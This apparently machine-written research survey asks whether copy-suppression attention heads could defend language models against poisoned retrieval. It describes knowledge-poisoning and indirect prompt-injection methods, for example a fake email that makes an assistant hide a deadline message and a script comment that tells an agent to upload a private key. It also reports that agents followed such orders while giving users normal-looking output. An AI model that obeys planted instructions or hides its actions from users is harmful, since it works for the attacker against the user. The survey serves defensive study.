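# Copy-suppression heads as a defense against poisoned retrieval

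## Poisoned retrieval and the model parts involved

Many chatbots and AI assistants search a document collection, the web or a mailbox and add what they find to the language model's prompt before the model replies. Anyone who can place a document where that search will find it can influence the reply. Copy-suppression heads are small components inside some language models that lower the probability of words the model is about to copy from its prompt. Strengthening these heads might therefore defend against planted documents, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

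### A planted answer and a planted order

A user asks a chatbot who the CEO of OpenAI is, and the chatbot searches a collection of documents for the answer. The model learned the right answer, Sam Altman, during training, but an attacker has added a passage to the collection saying that Apple's Tim Cook has taken the job. The search returns that passage, and the chatbot answers "Tim Cook". *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce what later work mostly calls knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents that state a false answer so that the model repeats it.

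Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content a model retrieves, so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which a user asked an email assistant to check for urgent messages. A fake marketing email in the inbox contained instructions for the assistant to mark another email, which had an important deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant did so and gave the user an ordinary-looking summary.

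The chatbot repeats something false, whereas the email assistant obeys someone it should not obey and may still write an entirely true summary. This difference matters a great deal for a defense that works by discouraging copying. The chatbot's false words appear in the planted document, so a component that lowers the probability of copied words at least acts on those words. The assistant's harmful act is a command to the mail program. The assistant may copy part of that command from the planted email, such as the identifier of the message to hide, but it does not have to copy the rest.

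Planting statements and planting instructions overlap a little, because an attacker can also plant an instruction to give a particular answer. Zou and colleagues tested such instructions for comparison. On one set of questions, the instructions worked 62% of the time, compared with 97% for their planted statements.

Both kinds of attack have been used outside the laboratory. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reports that the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a made-up article for his own website about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, and that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then told users how good he was at it. Gizmodo found that Anthropic's Claude had not picked up the claim and that Google's search overview later dropped it. Unlike in the OpenAI case, the models presumably had no remembered answer that conflicted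 with the planted one.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company Zscaler found websites whose hidden text tries to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings don't show how often such attempts work. A harmless experiment shows that simple hidden text can be enough. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers to a five-question algebra quiz. Both also solved a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file.

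### What the attacker controls

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question with documents that software fetches from a collection and places in the model's prompt. A RAG system has three parts: the collection, a retriever and the language model. In the usual design the retriever turns the question Q and every text T in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar content. It then scores each text:

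S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the vectors, and Sim measures how similar two vectors are, for instance by their dot product. The k texts with the highest scores, often five or ten, go into the prompt with the question.

The attacker can only plant documents in the collection. In the setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker cannot read the collection, query the model, or change the model's weights or the user's prompt. The attacker may also have no access to the retriever, or the retriever may be a public one whose parameters anyone can download. The attacker can plant a document by, for example, editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website that a crawler will visit, or working at the company that owns the collection. One planted page can reach many users, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that poisoned content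 can persist across queries and sessions because it enters before retrieval.

A planted text has to meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever has to pick the text, and the model has to give the attacker's answer once the text is in the prompt. The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would score very well with the retriever but give the model no information. So PoisonedRAG builds each text from two pieces, one for each condition.

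The paper compares the two parts of the attack, alone and together. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, texts designed only to be retrieved produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. False statements with nothing added to help retrieval produced it 69% of the time, and the two combined 97%, with five planted texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the false statements alone succeeded every time, so the text added to help retrieval is not always needed.

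The 97% figure comes from tests on older models, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, under conditions that favored the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker planted five, so planted texts usually filled nearly the whole context. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test shows whether a model follows a context the attacker dominates, not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. Korn instead plants one document among ten.

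No part of the language model can affect the retrieval condition, because the retriever has already selected the documents by the time the model runs. Some experiments therefore skip retrieval. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, mostly put the planted document straight into the retrieved set and measure only whether it changes the answer. This is a fairer test of a defense inside the model, but it overstates the danger to a real system, whose retriever might not have selected the document. An attacker can also spread the false claim over several documents, each plausible when read alone, as Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) do in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*.

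### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers can only add to the stream, a late layer has to undo what an early layer wrote by adding the opposite, which is roughly what a suppressing component does.

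After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. The model then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Only differences between logits matter here. Suppose the chatbot has written "The CEO of OpenAI is" and the logits are 3 for "Tim" and 2 for "Sam" (invented numbers). "Tim" is then e, or about 2.7, times as probable as "Sam". If some component lowers the logit of "Tim" by 1.5, "Sam" becomes about 1.6 times as probable as "Tim", and the answer most likely changes to "Sam". The component can correct the answer without any information about who runs OpenAI, because it only lowers "Tim" and the runner-up happened to be right.

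Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the model takes from a retrieved document has to pass through them. Research on copying therefore concentrates on heads. A head has two functions, which researchers analyze separately.

The QK part (for "query" and "key") sets where the head looks. For the current position i, the head computes a query vector q_i, and for each position j up to and including i, a key vector k_j. The attention weight is

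a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of these vectors and softmax is the same exponentiate-and-divide step as above, so that the weights add up to one. The OV part (for "output" and "value") sets what the head writes. It multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix W_OV, and the head adds the weighted sum to the residual stream:

h_i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j

Suppose a copying head and a copy-suppression head both attend from the end of the chatbot's sentence to "Tim" in the planted passage. The copying head writes a vector that raises the logit of "Tim", while the copy-suppression head writes one that lowers it. Researchers use the term "negative head" for a head whose main effect is to lower the model's confidence in particular tokens.

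A token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones, even when the earlier tokens belong to a different document. Dekel and colleagues argue that this is part of the problem with RAG, because tokens in a clean document can take in information from a poisoned document earlier in the prompt. Their defense changes the attention mask, which determines which positions can attend to which, so that retrieved documents cannot attend to one another. The question and the answer can still attend to all of them.

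Researchers commonly study what a head does through ablation, in which they remove the head's output, or replace it with its average over many prompts, and measure what changes. Suppose we multiply the head's output h_i by a number c. Setting c to 0 removes the head, setting it to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it above 1 strengthens the head. Ablation results do not establish what happens when c is above 1. A model that works well without a head may work poorly when that head's output is tripled, because the later layers never received such inputs in training.

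Activation steering leaves the heads alone and adds or subtracts a fixed vector v in the residual stream while the model runs:

x → x + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by running the model on two sets of prompts, such as ones where it follows an injected instruction and ones where it ignores it, and taking the difference between the average residual streams.

### Measuring attack and defense

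Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. For planted answers, most studies count an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. This test is easy to apply but sometimes wrong, since a reply can mention an answer in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, put one planted passage into the collection for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, with no defense. The planted answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine as unclear. A low attack success rate also does not imply high accuracy, because a model can avoid the planted answer by refusing to answer or by making a different mistake.

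Planted instructions need a different kind of test, one that shows what the model does. The best-known is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four environments: an office suite with email and calendar, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The model works there as an agent, calling tools to read and change things. Each environment has ordinary user tasks ("How many appointments do I have today?") and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so the office suite's 40 tasks and 6 goals give 240 cases, and all four environments together give 629. A later version has over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

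Debenedetti and colleagues put the attacker's text in places that an outsider could plausibly write to, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, for example whether money was transferred. They did not use a language model as the judge because an injection strong enough to take over the agent might also take over the judge.

AgentDojo reports attack success rate alongside benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. A low attack success rate means little without benign utility, since an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. A separate score, utility under attack, measures how often the agent solves the user's task despite the injection and without harmful side effects. In the 2024 runs, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues attributed to weaker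 models often failing at the attacker's task as well.

They also warn that it is very easy to build a defense that stops one particular attack. The serious test is against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and adjusts the attack to it.

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. AUROC measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can be misleading when attacks are rare. For example, a detector with a high AUROC might catch 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If one document in a thousand is poisoned, that detector raises about 55 false alarms for each poisoned document it catches.

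### How often attacks succeed now

The broadest recent measurement of attacks using planted instructions is *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), which gave agents command-line access in an isolated container and set them 40 tasks, such as debugging or deploying software. It hid 56 kinds of attack in the files, settings and terminal output that the agents would encounter. In one, a comment in a script tells the agent to upload a private access key. Across 19 models, a language-model judge found an average of 19.6% of the attacked runs compromised, and automatic checks for concrete traces found 15.4%.

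GPT-5 was at 26.3% and the newer GPT-5.4 at 12.6%. The gap was narrower on the automatic checks, where they scored 25.8% and 19.6%, so the real improvement may be smaller than the first figures suggest. The lowest figure, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, should not count as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. GPT-5 finished the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the injected order as another step in that task, so the user would have little reason to be suspicious.

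These rates depend heavily on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% succeeded again. They also tested adding explicit warnings against injected instructions to the prompt. On a subset of attacks and tasks chosen because agents did badly on them, the warnings cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The effect on ordinary task performance ranged from a large gain to a clear loss, depending on the model. These results are a baseline for judging any defense that intervenes inside the model.

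Dziemian and colleagues counted successful attacks differently. In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack generally had to trigger the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually cannot. But a low success rate per attempt is little reassurance when attackers can easily make many attempts.

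Planted answers still succeed more often than planted orders, as far as the two can be compared. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) used questions that the system answered correctly without interference. A single PoisonedRAG-style text then put the false answer into 30% to 46% of GPT-5.5's replies, depending on the set of questions, and into 40% to 66% of GPT-5.2's. PoisonedRAG is no longer the strongest attack of its kind. The best of the five they compared reached 69% to 91% on GPT-5.5. These figures come from string matching, so they are probably somewhat high. Korn tested the same model, GPT-5-mini, in different systems. One planted document succeeded 81.9% of the time in a plain RAG system and 24.4% in a design where the model uses its own code to examine a large body of text piece by piece.

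None of these studies covers the models that the leading laboratories released in autumn 2026, so the figures for those models could be better or worse.

### Three ways to use the parts inside

A defender with access to the model's internals has roughly three options. The first is to strengthen a component that already works against copying, which for copy-suppression heads means setting c above 1. The second is to steer the model away from obeying retrieved text by adding a vector to the residual stream. The third is to leave the model's behavior unchanged and monitor its attention weights or activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs) for signs that a planted document is influencing it. *RevPRAG* (2024), an early example of monitoring, looks for poisoned answers in the model's activations.

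All of this requires access to the model's internals, which anyone can get for an open-weight model by downloading its parameters. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can only send and receive text. It can't scale a head or read an activation, so only the model's developer could apply such a defense. Dekel and colleagues could test their method only on open models because it has to change the attention mask. For monitoring, a partial workaround would be to run the same documents through an open model first and monitor its internals. This could catch a suspicious document, but it would give only indirect evidence of how the closed model will react to it.

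## How copy-suppression heads work

The best-understood copy-suppression head is L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, both numbered from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analyzed this head in *Copy Suppression* and tried to explain what it does on ordinary web text. GPT-2 Small is tiny and outdated, but most of the detailed evidence about the mechanism comes from it.

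### "All's fair in love and"

When GPT-2 Small processes "All's fair in love and", components in the earlier layers raise the logit of "love", because a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely than usual to appear again. L10H7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", so "war" becomes the top prediction. In a blog post about the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that the model predicts "love and love" when they ablate L10H7.

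McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression in three steps. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, the head detects this prediction and attends back to the token, and the head lowers the token's logit. The attention step separates copy suppression from a general bias against repetition, because the head should mostly ignore a token in the context that no earlier component predicts.

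The same thing happens in ordinary text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the earlier layers favor "Adobe" again, and L10H7 lowers it so that "passwords" becomes the top prediction. To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were present: the repeated token was among the model's top ten predictions before L10H7 acted, it was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens that L10H7 lowered most.

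The head works the same way whether or not the copied word is correct, so it would lower the logit for "Sam" copied from an accurate passage about OpenAI just as it would lower the logit for "Tim" copied from the planted one.

### What the weights show

A head's weights are fixed once training ends, so researchers can calculate what it would do with every token in the vocabulary without running any text through the model. Imagine that L10H7 attends to a single position, and that this position contains information about one token only. The effect on all the logits is then one column of the matrix

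M_OV = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

W_E holds each token's starting vector, which passes through MLP₀, the feed-forward block of the first layer. In GPT-2 Small, the output of MLP₀ identifies tokens better than the starting vectors do. W_OV turns that output into what the head writes, and W_U turns what the head writes into logits. The result is a table with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens. The entry in the column for "love" and the row for "war" is the change in the logit of "war" when the head attends to "love". The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit.

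L10H7 has negative numbers on the diagonal, where a copying head would have large positive ones. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it, and for 98.86% it is in the most suppressed 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Calculations like this can mislead because real positions contain much more than one token's identity, so McDougall and colleagues also checked ordinary text. In 78.24% of the cases where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

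The token that a copy-suppression head suppresses most is often a variant of the one it attends to. For instance, when the head attends to "prisons", it suppresses "prison". In 42% of the cases from ordinary text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token shared the attended token's root or differed from it only in something like a capital letter, a leading space or a plural ending. Slightly changing the form of a planted answer would therefore probably not prevent its suppression.

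The other matrix describes where the head looks:

M_QK = W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Each row stands for a token that the model is predicting, and each column for a token at an earlier position. Each entry is the attention score that the earlier position receives. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal. For example, when the model predicts "love", the head gives its highest score to an earlier "love".

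L10H7 seems to respond to GPT-2's predictions, rather than just matching similar vectors as a head that looks for earlier copies of the current word would. Matching alone could also have made the diagonal stand out, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. But when McDougall and colleagues tested this by putting the vectors for reading a token on both sides of the calculation, the diagonal stood out much less.

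### How much of the head is copy suppression

These matrices show that L10H7 can perform copy suppression, but it might also do other things. McDougall and colleagues therefore built an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

The ablation has two parts. On the output side, for each earlier token, it keeps only the component of the head's resulting vector that lowers that token's logit. On the attention side, it keeps the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly and replaces the rest with their averages. In "All's fair in love and", this leaves the effect of "love" on the logit of "love".

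They then compared the model's predictions before and after. If π is the original probability distribution over the next token and π′ the distribution after an ablation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(π‖π′) = Σ_t π(t) log(π(t) / π′(t))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let D_CSPA be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_MA the average divergence when the head's whole direct output is replaced by its mean. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

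1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

The stripped-down head, with both its attention and its output restricted, scores 76.9% on a scale where 0% means it is no better than removing the head and 100% means it leaves every prediction unchanged. Restricting only the output gives 81.1%, and restricting only the attention gives 95.2%. With both restrictions, the score rises to 88.1% in the 1% of predictions for which removing the head matters most.

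The 76.9% figure depends on the metric. When McDougall and colleagues instead scored the ablation by the absolute change in the model's prediction error, it recovered only 45%. The same kind of ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although L10H7 scored highest. The experiment is good evidence that copy suppression is L10H7's main function, but it doesn't precisely measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains.

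Researchers understand what the head writes better than what makes it attend. The matrix calculation assumes that the query contains only the direction of the predicted token. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention on real text from that direction alone, they recovered just 25% of the head's effect. Grouping related tokens and fitting a correction for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The head evidently uses some further signal in the residual stream, but they could not say what it represents. A defender could not tell in advance from the model's intermediate predictions alone whether L10H7 would suppress a particular planted answer.

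### A small average effect, and three theories

Training minimizes a language model's loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-2 Small's loss on web text is a little over 3.03, and removing L10H7's direct effect raises it by roughly 0.01. This benefit is an average over cases that mostly cancel out. The head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them, which McDougall and colleagues found to be normal for heads in the last three layers.

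Most heads lower the entropy of the model's predictions, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. L10H7 raises entropy more than any other head, and another negative head, L11H10, also raises it noticeably. McDougall and colleagues also measured overconfidence by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. L10H7 reduces overconfidence, whereas most heads increase it.

One of three proposed theories of why training produces copy-suppression heads is that they reduce overconfidence. Raising a prediction from 99% to 99.9% barely lowers the loss if the prediction is right but adds a lot to it if the prediction is wrong, so a component that limits confidence can reduce the average loss. The entropy results fit this theory, but they would also fit the other two.

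Another theory is that the early layers learn a crude rule that words in the text tend to recur, and the negative heads correct the cases where it fails, such as "love and love." The remaining theory is that negative heads counteract a built-in tendency to repeat every word immediately. GPT-2 has this tendency because it uses the same vectors for reading and predicting, so a token's own vector automatically scores well as a prediction of what comes next. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of open models that keeps the two sets of vectors separate.

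Results from a very small model make the overconfidence theory look less general. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), a one-layer model with two attention heads learned to sort lists of ten numbers. With some training data, one head learned to copy numbers from the list and the other lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to. Ablating the suppressing head did not change the model's accuracy but increased the entropy of its predictions, so the head had been making them slightly more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads calibrate copying in whichever direction is needed, reducing confidence in a model that is often wrong and increasing it in one that is nearly always right. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose because both heads are in the same layer. The suppressing head cannot read what the copying head predicts,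 so it lacks the link between prediction and attention that defines copy suppression in L10H7.

### Suppression relaxes when copying stops

A sentence-completion task called indirect object identification shows how L10H7 reacts to changes elsewhere in the model. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a store, Mary hands over a bottle of milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The correct completion is "John". Researchers score the model by the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary".

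GPT-2 Small solves this task mainly with three "name mover" heads, which attend to "John" and raise its logit. L10H7 and L11H10 then also attend to "John" and lower its logit, but not enough to change the answer. According to McDougall and colleagues, these two heads apply the same rule as in "All's fair in love and", but here the copied word happens to be correct. Earlier researchers had noticed the effect and called the heads negative name movers, which made it look as if parts of the model were devoted to getting the task wrong.

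Removing the three name movers lowers the score by less than their own contribution because later components change their output, an effect called self-repair. A later head's share of the repair is the change in its contribution to the score, divided by the total change across all later heads. The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. With the name movers gone, the model predicts "John" less strongly, so these two heads attend to it less and subtract less from its logit.

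McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers, replacing it with the signal from prompts with other names. The heads then attended about equally to "John" and "Mary", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. When they scaled up a name mover's signal instead, the negative heads attended more to the copied name. Suppression therefore increases with the strength of the copying. If this carries over to retrieved documents, the heads would also suppress a planted answer more when the model copies it more strongly.

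Much of the rest of the repair comes from backup heads. Unlike copy-suppression heads, they raise the logit of a name they attend to, and they attend to it less while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and partly replace them.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 acts one layer earlier and weakens the model's prediction of the copied word, which leaves L11H10 less to suppress. If L10H7 is removed, L11H10 subtracts more. McDougall and colleagues traced up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss to this interaction. An experiment that removes one negative head will therefore understate how much suppression it normally provides. Strengthening L10H7 might also add less suppression than expected, because L11H10 would subtract less in response.

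### When the prompt contains a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on prompts that are closer to a poisoned document than web text or sentences about John and Mary are. They used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and included only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. When the prompt included the false statement, the model ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases.

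Ortu and colleagues found that the heads that favor the factual answer, "Apple", attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but do little to raise the logit of "Apple". L10H7 and L11H10 account for about 70% of the suppression of "Google". *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the analysis and found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. A head that appears to recall a fact from the model's memory may therefore only be suppressing a copied word, which matters for the research on "memory heads" in the next section.

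At their normal strength, the two heads oppose a planted answer but almost never stop the model from giving it. The prompts may exaggerate this failure, since "Redefine" is practically an instruction to accept the false statement. Ortu and colleagues made the model more likely to state the fact by multiplying a few attention values, but Campregher and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, found that strengthening such heads can also suppress correct facts.

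### Other models

There is less evidence for the three steps outside GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues ran the attention calculation on every head in GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model in the family. Two heads stood out for attending to the predicted token, and both were among the three that did most to lower the correct copied name in the John and Mary task. They did not repeat the ablation that yields the 76.9%, so it is unknown how much else these heads do.

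For Pythia and several other models, McDougall and colleagues relied on behavioral tests. If a random sequence of tokens contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, many models predict B. Some heads instead make B less likely, and the researchers call these anti-induction heads. Across models, heads that scored high on this test also tended to score high for suppressing the name in the John and Mary task, and L10H7 ranked first on both. These results establish only that the heads make a copied word less likely in two artificial settings. The correlation suggests that they apply a general rule to copied words, but it does not show that they suppress a word because earlier layers predict it.

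In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed suppression through training in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used the same kind of name task and found that for a period early in training, the models do worse than chance. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the models prefer "John", the name that appears twice. At the lowest point, the 160M model picks the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its general language ability is improving steadily.

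Part of the cause is a set of heads that copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the models' preference shifted toward the right answer. In another experiment, they kept the prompt the same and changed only the name the heads read at the first mention of "John". The heads then promoted the substituted name, which shows that they were copying.

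Suppressing heads were identified by finding the head in each fully trained model whose replacement did the most damage to the right answer, then tracing it back through training. In the 160M model this head, L8H9, gives less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" when the model is at its worst. A thousand training steps later it gives 85%, and at the end of training 93%. Over the same period, its direct effect on the logit of "John" goes from almost nothing to strongly negative.

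Dahiya and Blondin then copied the trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The table shows the average logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name, and the share of the total improvement during training that the transplant alone produced.

| Model | Early in training | With the transplanted head | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% |
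| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% |

These are large effects for a single head, and they show that suppression can be a separable part that works in a model that did not develop alongside it. They do not show the three-step mechanism. Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads for their effect on the answer and found that they attend to the repeated name and lower it. They did not test whether the heads attend to the name because earlier layers predict it, and a head that simply attended to any name appearing twice would pass the same tests. Its role in the task is different as well. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the right name, whereas L8H9 in Pythia lowers the wrong one. (Head numbers mean nothing across models. Pythia 160M has an L10H7 of its own, and it is among the heads that copy.)

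Copying develops before suppression, which fits the theory that negative heads arise to correct crude copying. McDougall and colleagues had suggested testing this theory on partly trained models. Two independently trained GPT-2 models show a similar order, since the heads that later suppress the repeated name have almost no effect early in training. Still, this order doesn't show that copying causes suppression to develop, and Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first.

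### Weaker suppression in larger models

The widest search for copy-suppression heads comes from research on compression. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) investigated why shrinking a model's weights hurts large models more than small ones. To test self-repair as one possible explanation, they searched for copy-suppression heads in six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and the OPT family.

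They applied the two weight calculations that McDougall and colleagues had used on L10H7 to a random sample of 2,048 tokens. A head's output score is the share of tokens that are among the five it suppresses most when it attends to them. Its attention score is the share of tokens that are among the five it attends to most when they are predicted. The head's overall score is the lower of the two. With a threshold of 0.5, one head qualified in Pythia 410M and two in Pythia 12B. But for the comparison across sizes, they took the two highest-scoring heads in every model regardless of score, so the label "copy-suppression head" may be generous for the heads from some models.

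On the John and Mary task, the two heads in Pythia 410M reduce the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, which is about 25% of the lead that remains. The reduction is 0.41 logits (9%) in GPT-2 XL and 0.2 logits (about 5%) in Pythia 12B. As a rough guide to what a defender could gain, doubling these heads' output would take another 1.1 logits off a copied word in Pythia 410M but only 0.2 in Pythia 12B, not counting any change in other components' output.

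Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot and need a correction. In the four smaller Pythia models, the lead of the right name over the wrong one peaks in a middle layer and then shrinks, whereas in the 6.9B and 12B models it is largest at the end. But the overshoot disappears when they compare the right name with the whole vocabulary rather than just the other name, so this explanation is tentative. A simpler possibility is that larger models spread suppression over more heads. The study would miss any suppression outside the chosen pair of heads, and two heads are a much smaller fraction of a 12B model than of a 410M one.

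The study also provides the best evidence outside GPT-2 Small that prediction drives suppression. When Gupta and colleagues removed the copying heads' signal only from the input of the suppressing heads, those heads suppressed the right name less. Together with the weight calculations, this covers all three steps, but only for one task, and the study didn't measure what else the heads do. The size of the response also varies between models. When they damaged the copying heads themselves, removing about 0.8 logits of support for the right name, weaker suppression restored 0.58 logits in the 410M model, practically nothing at 1B and 1.4B, 0.17 at 2.8B and 0.08 at 12B. In the largest OPT model they compared (6.7B), the suppressing heads made the damage slightly worse.

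## Turning down the heads that carry context into answers

A defender could weaken the heads that copy instead of strengthening the heads that work against copying. Researchers have mostly tested this on knowledge conflicts, in which the prompt gives one answer to a question and the model learned another in training. A poisoned document creates a knowledge conflict whenever the model has learned the right answer, but so does an accurate document about something that has changed since training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are football world champions and is then told that Spain beat them in the 2026 final. The model can't easily tell a poisoned document from an accurate update, so in most experiments the researchers decide in advance whether to favor the prompt or the model's memory, and then change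 the heads accordingly.

### What decides between memory and context

Fouilhé and colleagues measured whether 31 open models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-32B, follow the prompt or what they learned in training, without changing any heads. In the main test, the prompt states a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asks for that country's capital. They ran 47,299 combinations of a country and a false capital, and smaller tests on facts such as who wrote a book or which sport an athlete plays.

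Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, partly because they remember more. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give when it did. Familiarity also affected the answers of 17 of the 31 models. Pythia 12B gave the remembered capital in 11% of prompts about the tenth of countries mentioned least often and in 75% for the tenth mentioned most often. Familiarity made no difference in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

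The wording of the question could matter more than either. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the last line began "Of course, the capital of". Most experiments on editing heads use only a few prompt formats, so their results may not hold for others.

Two of the findings would help an attacker. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, all 31 models gave the false answer more often. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 39% to 97%. Repeating the claim also worked, and an attacker who plants several documents does this automatically. Pythia 2.8B preferred the false capital in 29% of prompts that stated it once, but when the prompt stated it twice, every Pythia model preferred it in 85% to 97%.

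The reason the longer passage works is less clear. In Pythia 2.8B, an unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false claim and the question, had nearly the same effect as a supporting passage. In many Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same paragraph made the false answer less common, by up to 39 percentage points. The smallest Pythia model hardly responded to the claim itself, since it favored "London" just as often when the prompt said that the capital was not London.

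### How the two answers reach the end of the prompt

In most of these models, the preference for one answer becomes visible only in the second half of the layers. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, had already traced how this preference arises in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital. They used only questions that the model answered correctly from memory. To find out where the last token gets its information, they blocked its attention to one part of the prompt at a time, across nine neighboring layers, and measured the change in the answer's probability.

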